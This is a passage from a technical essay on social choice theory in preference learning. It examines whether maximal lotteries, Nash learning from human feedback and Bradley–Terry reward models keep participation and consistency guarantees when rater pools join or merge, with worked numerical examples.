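To see whether a rater can lose by joining, let $p'$ be the lottery before they join and $p$ the lottery afterwards. Write $M(p,p')$ for the average margin when one player draws from $p$ and the other from $p'$, and $N(p,p')$ for the same average using only the newcomer's preferences (+1 if they prefer the first option, −1 if they prefer the second). Neither lottery loses in its own pool, so

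$$M(p,p') + N(p,p') \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad M(p',p) = -M(p,p') \ge 0.$$

Adding the two gives $N(p,p') \ge 0$. So if the newcomer drew once from each lottery, they would be at least as likely to prefer the draw from the new lottery as the draw from the old one.

*Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2015) also applies this argument to groups. The members' gains and losses under this measure cannot add up to a net loss, so at least one member is no worse off, though others may be worse off. The paper also proves the converse that a rule must return maximal lotteries if it gives a Condorcet winner all the probability, ignores duplication of the pool and satisfies this group form of participation.

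Comparing two draws is an unusual way to measure satisfaction, and under expected utility a rater can lose by joining. For example, the six raters of pool 1 produce the equal lottery. If a seventh joins with the ranking A > B > C, then A beats B by 3, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 1. The new lottery gives A 43%, B 14% and C 43%, which raises the probability of both the newcomer's favourite and their last choice. As in the earlier example of two lotteries where neither dominates the other, the newcomer loses if their utility for B is more than halfway from C's to A's. Under the two-draw comparison, the old and new lotteries are equal.

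Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015), in *Incentives for Participation and Abstention in Probabilistic Social Choice*, distinguish several degrees of protection based on expected utility. The table also includes the two-draw guarantee, and its entries are for strict rankings.

| Guarantee to a rater who joins | Maximal lottery | Equal lottery among tied Borda winners | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
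| Staying out is never better for every possible utility function | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A draw with them is at least as likely to be better as worse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expected utility never falls, whatever their utilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expected utility rises unless their favourite was already certain | No | No | Yes |

Even a rule that selects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise gives every option the same probability, provides the guarantee in the top row. No rule that always selects the Condorcet winner from lists of four or more options can guarantee that expected utility never falls, because Moulin's no-show paradox then applies again.

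Random dictatorship has the best record in the table because each newcomer adds a little probability to their own favourite and takes it proportionally from everything else. It also satisfies reinforcement, since merging two pools averages their lotteries. But if one rater in a hundred puts a harmful response first, the system gives that response 1% of the time, even if the other 99 rank it last. If raters can report ties, two of them can also both do better by leaving together under the usual extension of the rule.

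With four or more options, no randomised rule can reward every newcomer under the two-draw comparison if it must also treat all raters alike and all options alike, and never select a lottery when another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022) proved this in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*. With three or fewer options, such a rule exists.

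### Reaching the lottery by training

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) trains a language model to play this game. The developer fits a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a rater prefers the first. Unlike a reward model, it does not have to give each response a single score, so it can represent cyclic preferences.

In each training step, the model writes a response, an opponent (often a copy of the model) writes another, and the preference model estimates which would win. The update raises the probability of responses that tend to win. The target is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The payoff is the chance of winning minus one half, which is half the margin when margins are shares of the pool. For a given prompt, the equilibria are therefore exactly the maximal lotteries.

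Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this equivalence and show that it still holds when raters have to choose between responses they like equally, provided they choose at random. Raters who favor whichever response appears first would violate that assumption, so the developer should randomize the order of the responses.

They also tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The prompt asked for a favourite colour out of red, blue and green. Each dataset had 2,048 comparisons from a simulated population. They trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF, using a reward model, and another by self-play.

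| Simulated population | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 3 blue > red > green; 2 red > green > blue | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same people, without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| A three-way cycle | Always green | About a third each |

The population in the top row is the five-rater profile from the beginning, with blue as A, red as B and green as C. RLHF selected the Borda winner and self-play selected the Condorcet winner, as the theory predicts. In the cycle, all three colours had the same Borda score, so RLHF's choice of green was an accident of training. The experiments are clean demonstrations, but they used only one prompt and three one-word answers, so they do not establish how closely self-play approaches a maximal lottery over realistic responses. They also held the population fixed during each run, so they did not test participation.

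### The penalty for leaving the reference model

As in standard RLHF, developers add a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\mu$, usually the starting model. If $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that policy $\pi$ beats $\pi'$, the modified game uses

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a policy has moved from the reference, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. This game always has exactly one equilibrium, $p$. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, gives its form, in which $R(y;p)$ is the chance that response $y$ beats a response drawn from the policy:

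$$p(y) \propto \mu(y)\, e^{R(y;p)/\tau}.$$

The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation has to be solved numerically. In the five-rater profile, with equal reference probabilities, $\tau = 0.1$ gives A 64%, B 31% and C 5%. The Condorcet winner, A, no longer gets all the probability, but it gets about 99% with a lighter penalty of $\tau = 0.02$.

Population-consistency still holds with the penalty terms included. If no policy beats $p$ in either pool's modified game, none beats it in the average of the two games, because the penalty terms are the same in both. Both pools must therefore use the same reference policy and the same $\tau$. A company that trained its French and Brazilian models from different starting points would lose the guarantee.

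In *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), Korkmaz proves that this equilibrium satisfies population-consistency, independence of irrelevant alternatives (roughly, that other options do not affect a choice between two), a modified form of Pareto optimality, and approximate strategy-proofness, which limits what a rater can gain by lying. These results do not hold for every kind of penalty. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* similarly finds that the penalty improves the axiomatic properties of the maximal-lottery rule, whereas the Borda count, which standard RLHF implements, still violates key axioms with a penalty.

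Participation is not on that list, and it can fail. Suppose every rater in a pool has the ranking A > B > C, the reference gives the three responses equal probability, and $\tau = 0.5$. The equilibrium gives A 58.1%. An equal number of newcomers then join who like A best and are indifferent between B and C. Their indifference brings B and C closer in probability, and A's probability falls to 57.7%. The newcomers have made A less likely even though everyone in the merged pool likes it best. A developer would therefore be wrong to promise that feedback never hurts, although the loss here is tiny and disappears as $\tau$ approaches zero.

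The penalty also weakens the guarantee that no response beats the policy more than half the time. Rearranging the equilibrium condition shows that a response $y$ can beat the trained policy with probability at most $\tfrac12 + \tau \log(1/\mu(y))$. With $\tau = 0.01$, a response that the reference model writes one time in a thousand can win at most 57% of the time. Most long texts have far smaller probabilities, for which the bound soon exceeds 100% and gives no guarantee.

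The result for average welfare is better. Halpern and colleagues measure *distortion*, which is how far, in the worst case, the average utility of a rule's outcome falls below the best possible. Among rules that use only anonymous comparisons generated by the Bradley–Terry model, maximal lotteries have essentially the lowest distortion. The penalized version has the same guarantee when its policy is compared with the best policy that is no further from the reference than its own.

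### When a small shift in the pool changes everything

Population-consistency does not guarantee a stable result when the mix of raters changes. *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three models and two groups of users. Each margin here is the difference between two shares of comparisons, so 0.6 means that 80% go one way and 20% the other.

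| Group | Model 1 over 2 | Model 2 over 3 | Model 1 over 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Spanish | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

If a share $\alpha$ of the pool is English, two of the merged margins stay at 0.6 and only model 1's margin over model 3 changes:

$$0.6\alpha - 0.6(1-\alpha) = 0.6(2\alpha - 1).$$

At $\alpha = 0.55$ this is +0.06, so model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. At $\alpha = 0.45$ it is −0.06, and the three models form a cycle. The rule for cycles gives probabilities in the ratio 0.6 to 0.06 to 0.6, so models 1 and 3 each get 47.6% and model 2 gets 4.8%.

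The jump happens at exactly 50%, where models 1 and 3 tie. Just above that point, model 1 gets all the probability, and just below it, models 1 and 3 get about half each. The axiom doesn't apply here, because the English group selects model 1 and the Spanish group selects the equal lottery, so they have no choice in common. On a leaderboard, a few weeks of unusual traffic could therefore halve a leading model's share even if nobody's preferences changed.

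It also means one group can do badly. When English speakers make up 55% of the pool, Spanish speakers get model 1 every time, although 80% of their comparisons favor model 3 over it.

### Robust lotteries

Khalaf and colleagues propose a *robust lottery*, which is chosen to make its worst result over a range of plausible mixes of groups as good as possible. The range is set by $\rho$, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the largest share of the total weight that can move from some groups to others. At $\rho = 0$ the result is an ordinary maximal lottery, and at $\rho = 1$ the range includes every mix, even a pool made up entirely of one group.

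In the two-language example, the robust lottery for $\rho = 1$ chooses model 1 with probability 2/3 and model 2 with probability 1/3. The table compares win rates against whichever model does best against the lottery in each group.

| Lottery | Probability of models 1, 2, 3 | Lowest win rate, English | Lowest win rate, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal, 55% English | 100%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 20% |
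| Maximal, 45% English | 47.6%, 4.8%, 47.6% | 34% | 37% |
| Robust | 66.7%, 33.3%, 0% | 40% | 40% |

The robust lottery includes model 2, even though it loses to model 1 in both languages, because model 2 beats model 3, which Spanish speakers prefer to model 1. The lottery also stays the same whatever the share of English speakers.

But robust lotteries can violate population-consistency when there are three or more options. In the counterexample of Khalaf and colleagues, each of two pools has a range of possible margins instead of a single set. Splitting the probability evenly between options 2 and 3 is optimal in both pools and guarantees a win rate of 25%. In the merged pool, putting a third on option 2 and two thirds on option 3 guarantees 33%. Shifting probability towards option 3 is risky in each pool for a different reason, and averaging the pools reduces both risks. The reason to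 shift is the same in both pools, so averaging does not weaken it.

They argue that population-consistency is the wrong condition for a rule that guards against the worst case, since the worst case can change when pools are merged. That describes the rule fairly, but it doesn't solve the problem for a developer who has promised two countries that the model they both chose will still be chosen after a merger. The developer can keep that promise when the same model is a Condorcet winner under every plausible mix in both pools.

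They tested the method on votes from Arena (then called LMArena) cast from April to July 2025. Restricting the data to 23 models and four languages left 37,109 votes, of which 26,172 were on English prompts, 4,842 on Polish, 3,530 on Russian and 2,565 on Chinese. The voters were anonymous and could be grouped only by language.

The ordinary maximal lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With $\rho = 1$, the robust lottery spread its weight over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held out from the calculation, larger values of $\rho$ raised the win rate in the worst-served language and modestly lowered it in the best-served ones. The gap between win rates on the votes used in the calculation and on the held-out votes shrank from about 6 percentage points to about 2, so the robust lottery also overfitted less. A second dataset, HUMAINE, with voters grouped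 by ethnicity, showed the same trade-off.

The evidence that languages disagree about particular pairs of models is weaker. The most disputed pair was Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4, where two randomly chosen groups would disagree 47% of the time. Opus 4 did better on English prompts, and Gemini did better in the other three languages. But those three languages had only 32 comparisons in total, five of them in Chinese, so some of the apparent disagreement is probably due to chance.

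This matters for choosing $\rho$. Khalaf and colleagues give a formula for the value needed to allow for random error in the groups' shares. For four groups and 37,109 votes, at 95% confidence, the value is about 0.025. A developer who picks a much larger value is guarding against real changes in who votes. But the formula assumes each group's margins are known exactly, and five Chinese comparisons are far too few to justify that assumption.

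## Fitting a reward model to comparisons: which guarantees survive

The proofs for scoring rules and maximal lotteries assume that every rater judges every pair of options, which raters who train AI systems seldom do. Without that assumption, some protection still applies to the fitted scores as a whole, but not to the highest-scoring response.

### What minimising a sum of losses guarantees

A developer fits a reward model by choosing the function $r$ with the smallest *loss*, which is the sum of the penalties for all recorded comparisons. Let $L_R(r)$ be the loss on the French comparisons and $L_{R'}(r)$ the loss on the Brazilian ones. Suppose one function $r^*$ has the smallest loss in both pools. Then for every other function $r$ that the developer could have chosen,

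$$L_R(r^*) + L_{R'}(r^*) \le L_R(r) + L_{R'}(r).$$

If $r^*$ is the best fit for each of two pools, it is also the best fit for the merged pool, because the loss on the merged data is the sum of the losses on the two parts. Another function can tie with $r^*$ on the merged pool only if it ties with $r^*$ on both parts. Fitting a reward model this way therefore satisfies reinforcement in full, with the reward function as the outcome.

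For participation, let $r$ be the best fit before a newcomer arrives, $r'$ the best fit afterwards, and $\ell$ the loss on the newcomer's own comparisons. Then

$$L(r) \le L(r') \quad\text{and}\quad L(r') + \ell(r') \le L(r) + \ell(r), \quad\text{so}\quad \ell(r') \le \ell(r).$$

After the newcomer joins, the reward model fits their comparisons at least as well as it did before. Both arguments are the same as for sums of points, with functions replacing options and losses replacing points. They work for any loss and any kind of model, from a table of scores to a neural network.

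Developers often add a penalty for large scores. Joining stays safe, because the penalty can count as part of $L$, but merging is safe only if the penalty grows in proportion to the data. Training also has to find the true minimum, which nobody can ensure for a neural network. If each run ends within $\delta$ of the smallest possible loss, the newcomer's loss can rise by up to $2\delta$. A run on a million comparisons that misses the minimum by 0.001 per comparison has $\delta = 1{,}000$, while a rater who made 50 comparisons has a loss of only about 35 even if the model gives both options equal probability every time. Training error can therefore easily make the guarantee useless for a single rater.

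### Voting rules as statistical estimates

The merging result has a counterpart in voting theory. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) supposed that there is a correct outcome and that each vote is a noisy observation of it. A maximum-likelihood rule selects the outcome under which the recorded votes are most probable. If the votes are independent, their probabilities multiply, so their negative logarithms add to give a loss like the one above. So if a rule selects the same outcome for two pools but a different one for the merged pool, it is not the maximum-likelihood rule for any model of independent, identically distributed votes.

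The answer depends on what counts as an outcome. Scoring rules are maximum-likelihood estimates both of a winner and of a ranking. Copeland's rule, maximin and ranked pairs are neither. Instant runoff is an estimate of a ranking but not of a winner, as these two pools of 13 raters show:

| Pool | Rankings | Removed first | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 C > A > B; 4 A > B > C; 6 B > A > C | C | A beats B, 7 to 6 |
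| 2 | 3 B > A > C; 4 A > C > B; 6 C > A > B | B | A beats C, 7 to 6 |

In the merged pool, B and C have nine first places each and A has eight, so A is eliminated first even though it won in both pools. The pools agreed on the winner but not on the ranking, which was A > B > C in one and A > C > B in the other. Kemeny's rule likewise preserves a ranking that both pools share, but not necessarily a shared winner.

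A Bradley–Terry fit estimates a score for every response, so its guarantee is even narrower. The theorem does not apply when two pools have different scores, even if they agree on the best response or the complete ranking.

The result requires independence. Conitzer and Sandholm show that without it, every voting rule gives the best estimate under some model of the noise.

### When Bradley–Terry is a Borda count

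There is one design under which the ranking is safe too. Write $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and let $n_{xy}$ be the number of comparisons between $x$ and $y$ and $W_x$ the number of comparisons that $x$ won. If every response can take its own score, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives one *score equation* for each response:

$$\sum_{y \ne x} n_{xy}\,\sigma(r(x) - r(y)) = W_x.$$

The fitted scores must predict as many wins for each response as it really had. Suppose raters compared every pair $n$ times. Adding $n/2$ to both sides, as if each response had also played itself, turns the equation into

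$$n \sum_{y} \sigma(r(x) - r(y)) = W_x + \tfrac{n}{2},$$

where the sum now includes $x$. The left side is the same increasing function of $r(x)$ for every response, so a response with more wins has a higher score. The number of wins is the Borda total. Halpern and colleagues give a version of this proof and trace the score equation back to Zermelo, who studied tournaments in the 1920s.

Both requirements now hold for the order of any two responses if each pool compares every pair equally often and a newcomer compares every pair once. The argument is the same as for sums of points.

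Small changes to the procedure can undo this. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, an older alternative to Bradley–Terry, uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia drew random pairs of datasets with three responses and equally many comparisons of each pair of responses. In about 1.5% of the draws, fitting this model to either dataset put two responses in the same order, but fitting it to the merged data did not.

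A more common change is to replace several raters' labels for a pair with the majority label before fitting. Halpern and colleagues point out that many prominent developers do this, and that the resulting ranking follows Copeland's rule instead of Borda's. Each label then depends on everyone who judged the pair, so the loss is no longer a sum over raters and the merging guarantee fails.

### How uneven assignment reverses a merger

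Suppose raters compare A with C and B with C, but nobody compares A with B. The scores below set C's score to zero.

| Group | A's wins over C | B's wins over C | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 of 20 (95%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 2.94 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Merged | 139 of 220 (63%) | 191 of 220 (87%) | 0.54 | 1.88 |

The scores are easy to check because, when a response has only one opponent, the difference between its score and the opponent's is the logarithm of the ratio of its wins to its losses. Each group's reward model ranks A first, but the merged model ranks B first and predicts that B would beat A 79% of the time.

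This is the same reversal as in the thumbs-up table. Group 1 tends to prefer anything to C, and it supplied 91% of B's comparisons but only 9% of A's. Asking for comparisons instead of ratings removes differences in how readily people approve of things in general, but not differences in how they feel about the other response in the comparison. A developer could easily produce such data by adding response B to the collection after group 2 had finished most of its work.

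Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with a different cause. In each of their two datasets, A beats C in 6 of 10 comparisons. In the first, C also beats B in 100 of 101, and in the second, B also beats A in 100 of 101. The models fitted to each dataset separately both rank A above C. In the merged data, the comparisons of C with B and B with A outweigh the direct comparisons of A with C, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks C first and A last. It predicts that C beats A 98% of the time, although A won 12 of their 20 comparisons.

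Noothigattu and colleagues call this behaviour sensible. It is sensible if all the raters share one taste and differ only by chance, because the two lopsided results are then much better evidence than a 12–8 split. But if the datasets come from different groups, neither group has shown both a strong preference for C over B and a strong preference for B over A. The model combines one group's preference with the other's and treats the result as everyone's.

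*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a formula that helps to separate the two causes. Bradley–Terry training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and predicted win rates, weighting each pair by how often raters compared it. The weights make no difference if some set of scores reproduces every win rate exactly. If none does, as with the chain, the model makes its errors on the pairs with little data. In the table, the merged scores fit the merged win rates perfectly. The problem there comes from the win rates, which mix the two groups in different proportions for different pairs.

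Giving every response the same number of comparisons is not enough either. A and B each have 220 in the merged table. *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments* (Csató, 2017) proves that if a method gives a higher rank for equal results against stronger opponents, it cannot always preserve an order on which two tournaments agree when the tournaments are combined. This holds even if all players play the same number of matches in each tournament.

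His example has four players. In the first tournament, A and C each draw with both B and D, so all four tie. In the second, A and B each lose to C and draw with D, so A and B tie again. But over the two tournaments, B has met C twice and A has met D twice. C is stronger than D, so B must rank above A. The score equations adjust for opponent strength in this way, so the theorem applies to Bradley–Terry.

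It helps if every *pair* meets equally often. In *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (2016), Csató found a similar conflict between correcting for opponents' strength and ignoring, when ranking two players, the matches that involve neither of them. The conflict disappears in round-robin tournaments, where everyone plays everyone.

### How joining can hurt

Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, under Bradley–Terry and many related models, adding a single comparison in which $x$ beats $y$ never lowers $x$ relative to any other response and never raises $y$ relative to any other. They interpret this as an incentive to participate. The rater's answer cannot hurt $x$ relative to $y$, but the rater may care more about some third response.

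Suppose A has won 149 of 250 comparisons with C (59.6%) and B has won 29 of 49 (59.2%), so A ranks first. A newcomer with the ranking A > B > C is shown only B and C, and truthfully picks B. B now has 30 wins in 50 (60%) and overtakes A, the newcomer's favourite. Every guarantee so far still holds, since B rose after winning a comparison and the newcomer's own loss fell from 0.52 to 0.51.

The same thing happened earlier with a count of wins minus losses, and there it was enough to let the newcomer compare every pair. Here it isn't. Suppose A has won 405 of 1,000 comparisons with C and B has won 4 of 10. With C's score at zero, A has −0.385 and B has −0.405. The newcomer now submits all three comparisons, A over B, A over C and B over C, and the score equations become

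$$1001\,\sigma(r_A) + \sigma(r_A - r_B) = 407, \qquad 11\,\sigma(r_B) + \sigma(r_B - r_A) = 5.$$

The fitted scores are about −0.380 for A and −0.369 for B, so B has overtaken A. Before the newcomer joined, B's predicted chance was 40% against C and about even against A. B's win over C therefore adds 0.6 of a win relative to expectation, and its loss to A subtracts about 0.5. This net gain is small, but B has so few comparisons that its score rises noticeably. A gained more, about 1.1 wins over expectation, but its score hardly changes because it has a thousand comparisons. The total loss on the newcomer's comparisons still fell, from 2.503 to 2.494, because the better fit on B against C outweighed the worse fit on A against B.

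In that example, C, the newcomer's last choice, stays first throughout, and only second place changes. With a fourth response, a full and truthful ballot can move the newcomer's favourite out of first place. Suppose A has won 605 of 1,000 comparisons with each of C and D, B has won 6 of 10 with each, and C and D have each won 500 of their 1,000 comparisons with each other. Measured from the average of C and D, A leads B by 0.426 to 0.405. After a newcomer with the ranking A > B > C > D compares all six pairs, B leads A by 0.461 to 0.429. New responses usually have far fewer comparisons than old ones, so a developer who keeps adding responses should expect situations like this.

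### The same fault in maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback avoids some of these problems. A Condorcet winner in both groups still wins in the merged data, whatever the proportions, because an average of two positive margins is positive. (Raters in each group must have compared it with every rival.)

When there is no Condorcet winner, uneven assignment breaks population-consistency. Suppose that in each of two groups, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. All three margins are 0.6 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 2, so both groups select the equal lottery. Suppose also that group 1 supplied 90% of the comparisons between A and B, 50% of those between B and C, and 10% of those between C and A.

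| Pair | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 1's share | Merged margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 90% | 0.56 |
| B over C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.40 |
| C over A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 10% | 0.24 |

By the rule for cycles, the merged lottery gives A 33%, B 20% and C 47%. Both groups wanted the three responses treated equally, but C gained because group 1, which has stronger preferences, supplied most of the comparisons between A and B, the pair that doesn't include C.

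### Reward models that have to generalise

So far each response has had its own score. A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, so fitting one pair can worsen the fit on another. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, where a response is a list of numbers and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Each rater also ranks responses by a weighted sum, using their own weights. They proved that for Bradley–Terry and a wide range of other convex losses, the fitted reward can rank $y$ above $x$ even though every rater prefers $x$. This can happen even if raters compare all pairs equally often.

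The following example uses the observation in Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, that four responses are enough. The responses differ in detail and warmth. Raters 1 and 2 like both qualities equally, while rater 3 dislikes detail and doesn't care about warmth. Each rater compares all six pairs.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to raters 1 and 2 | Value to rater 3 | Fitted reward |
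|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.54 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.01 | −0.0007 |

The best-fitting weights are about 0.325 for detail and 0.216 for warmth. All three raters prefer D to C, yet the model gives C the higher reward. C and D are so similar that getting their order wrong adds almost nothing to the loss, so the disagreements over A, B and C determine the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to spending a limited budget, with more going to comparisons between responses that differ greatly, or that differ in the same way as many other pairs.

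This example breaks both requirements for the order of C and D. A linear model can reproduce the rankings of raters 1 and 2 perfectly, with D above C. Rater 3 also prefers D, but adding rater 3's data puts D below C. The same failure occurs with any rule that gets a single rater's order right but sometimes overrules a unanimous pool. If we add the members of such a pool one at a time, then at some step the rule ranks $x$ above $y$ on the existing pool's data and on the newcomer's data, but not on the combined data.

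Hollender and Kraiczy show that a larger reward model can still violate unanimity, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded weights. Changing the data works better in theory. They prove that a linear reward respects unanimity, even on responses absent from the training data, if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction.

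For the Bradley–Terry loss, the reason is that it splits into two parts:

$$\log(1 + e^{-z}) = \log\!\left(2\cosh\tfrac{z}{2}\right) - \tfrac{z}{2},$$

where $z$ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The first part is the same whichever response the rater picks. With evenly spread directions, it depends only on how large the fitted weights are, not on where they point. The second part pulls the weights towards each rater's own direction, with equal force for raters who make equally many comparisons. The fitted weights therefore point in the direction of the sum of the raters' directions, each scaled to length one.

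So the argument for sums applies again. If every rater's comparisons follow this design, merging and joining are both safe for the order of any two responses, even when the raters disagree. The response that most raters prefer can still lose, as Hollender and Kraiczy also prove. No developer can balance real text this exactly, but the result suggests balancing the kinds of difference that raters judge as well as the number of times each pair appears.

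Other researchers have changed the rule instead of the data. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top, trying responses in Copeland's order and accepting one only if a linear reward can put it in that position without overruling a unanimous preference. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) add a separate correction to each response's linear reward and look for the smallest corrections that respect unanimity and as many majorities as possible.

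The corrections exist only for responses that raters have judged, so a deployed model can't use them. A variant that takes this into account produced a linear reward with 16.12% fewer violations of unanimity and majority preference than linear Bradley–Terry, on real data with labels from individual annotators. This figure doesn't cover Young's consistency axiom or the no-show paradox. With the corrections, the method always gives the highest reward to the Condorcet winner if there is one. By the theorems about majority rule, it must therefore sometimes violate consistency when pools merge and produce the no-show paradox when raters join.

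### Repairing the assignment

If the developer controls who compares what, the simplest repair is to have every rater compare every pair on a short list. Each rater then makes six comparisons for four responses, or 45 for ten. If the reward model gives each response a separate score, this restores the Borda ranking and both guarantees.

For longer lists, the developer can draw pairs at random, using the same probabilities for every rater in every pool. In a large dataset, each group then supplies about the same share of the comparisons for every pair, which prevents reversals like the one in the table of A, B and C. Random assignment does less for a single rater, because someone who draws the pair B and C can still hurt A, even though the other two pairs would have given them a chance to help it.

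When the data already exist, the developer can reweight them, but the weights have to take account of the groups. In the merging example, A stays first if the groups get equal weight within each pair. A's win rate over C is then the average of 95% and 60%, or 77.5%, and B's is the average of 90% and 55%, or 72.5%. Giving the two pairs equal weight in the merged data changes nothing, since each already has 220 comparisons. Weighting the groups equally adds noise, because group 2's 20 comparisons of B with C then count as much as group 1's 200.

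Reweighting does not make joining safe. Suppose A and B have split 1,000 direct comparisons evenly, and, as before, A has won 405 of 1,000 comparisons against C and B has won 4 of 10 against C. If each pair has equal weight, the model ranks responses by the sum of their win rates, which is 0.905 for A and 0.900 for B. A newcomer with the ranking A > B > C who compares all three pairs raises A's sum to 0.906 and B's to 0.954. B now ranks above A, even though the newcomer prefers A, because one more win changes a win rate much more after ten comparisons than after 1,000.

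Some weights preserve consistency. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies, so that these cannot distort the scores. Each pair's weight is the product of its two responses' weights. The resulting ranking is a Borda count in which wins over unusual responses count for more. The weights depend on the list of responses, not on who judged them, so if both pools cover the same list, their weighted totals can still be added together.

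The most thorough fix is to model each rater separately, have each model predict a complete ballot, and add up the ballots. Noothigattu and colleagues describe such a system for a nonprofit that distributes donated food. It fits a model to each stakeholder's comparisons and uses the Borda count to combine the predicted rankings. They contrast it with a project on kidney exchanges, which fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to many people's pooled comparisons.

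With a separate model for each rater, both guarantees hold for the predicted ballots, even if raters saw different pairs. They hold for the raters' real preferences only as far as the predictions are right. This also requires each model to use only its own rater's data. If the developer pools data across raters, which is tempting when each rater makes few comparisons, a new rater can change the ballots predicted for everyone else.

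*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how to rank models by their average value to users. One comparison per person and task is not enough to do this, even with unlimited people. For example, suppose model x leads by 1.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale for 60% of users, and model y leads by 3 for the other 40%. Then x wins 51% of the comparisons, but y's average score is 0.3 higher. Repeating the comparison with the same person shows how strong their preference is.

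The obvious method estimates each person's scores within a fixed range and averages them. The number of repetitions it needs grows with $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between two models' averages, because cutting off extreme estimates biases the result. With better estimators, the number grows only with $\log(1/\Delta)$, and no method can improve on that in the worst case. A randomised method needs only a constant number of repetitions on average. All of these results assume that the repetitions are independent, but a person who sees the same two answers again may remember what they said.

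Existing datasets fall well short of this. Aiyer and Shao note that Arena's data from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that no two annotators rate the same item in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, and that HelpSteer2, an earlier relative of HelpSteer3-Preference, comes without annotator identities. Developers can't fit separate models if the data don't record who made each judgement, or reweight groups that the data don't identify, so a developer who might want to do either later has to keep those labels from the start.

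## Weighting people and groups when their numbers change

Once a dataset records who made each judgement, the developer has to decide whether to give equal weight to each judgement, each person or each group. Standard training weights each judgement equally, so the busiest raters have the most influence. For *WebGPT* (2021), a question-answering model that could browse the web, five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of the data. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80%.

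In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a model that chooses between two responses with the probabilities its fitted scores imply. They prove that if people's preferences are weighted sums of features and the training prompts resemble those in use, the model helps and harms people exactly as if, for each prompt, it picked a rater with probability equal to their share of the judgements and copied that rater's choice.

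When the pool grows, influence shifts differently under each of the three units. Suppose group 1 has 10 raters who make 100 judgements each, and group 2 has 40 raters who make 10 each. Ten more people then join group 1 and make 10 judgements each.

| What counts equally | Share of group 1 | Share of one original member of group 1 | Share of one member of group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judgement | 71% → 73% | 7.1% → 6.7% | 0.71% → 0.67% |
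| Each person | 20% → 33% | 2.0% → 1.7% | 2.0% → 1.7% |
| Each group | 50% → 50% | 5.0% → 2.5% | 1.25% → 1.25% |

Newcomers take a little influence from everyone when judgements or people are weighted equally, but when groups are weighted equally, they take it only from members of their own group, who are probably the people most like them.

Counting each person equally keeps both guarantees if every rater submits a complete ballot, because each ballot then adds a fixed number of points. With partial ballots, an extra answer can reduce a rater's support for an option they chose earlier. Suppose a rater has compared only A with B and picked A. Under wins minus losses, this adds 2 points to A's lead over B. If the rater then compares C with D, each judgement counts half, and the rater's contribution to A's lead falls to 1 point.

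### Why weight groups at all

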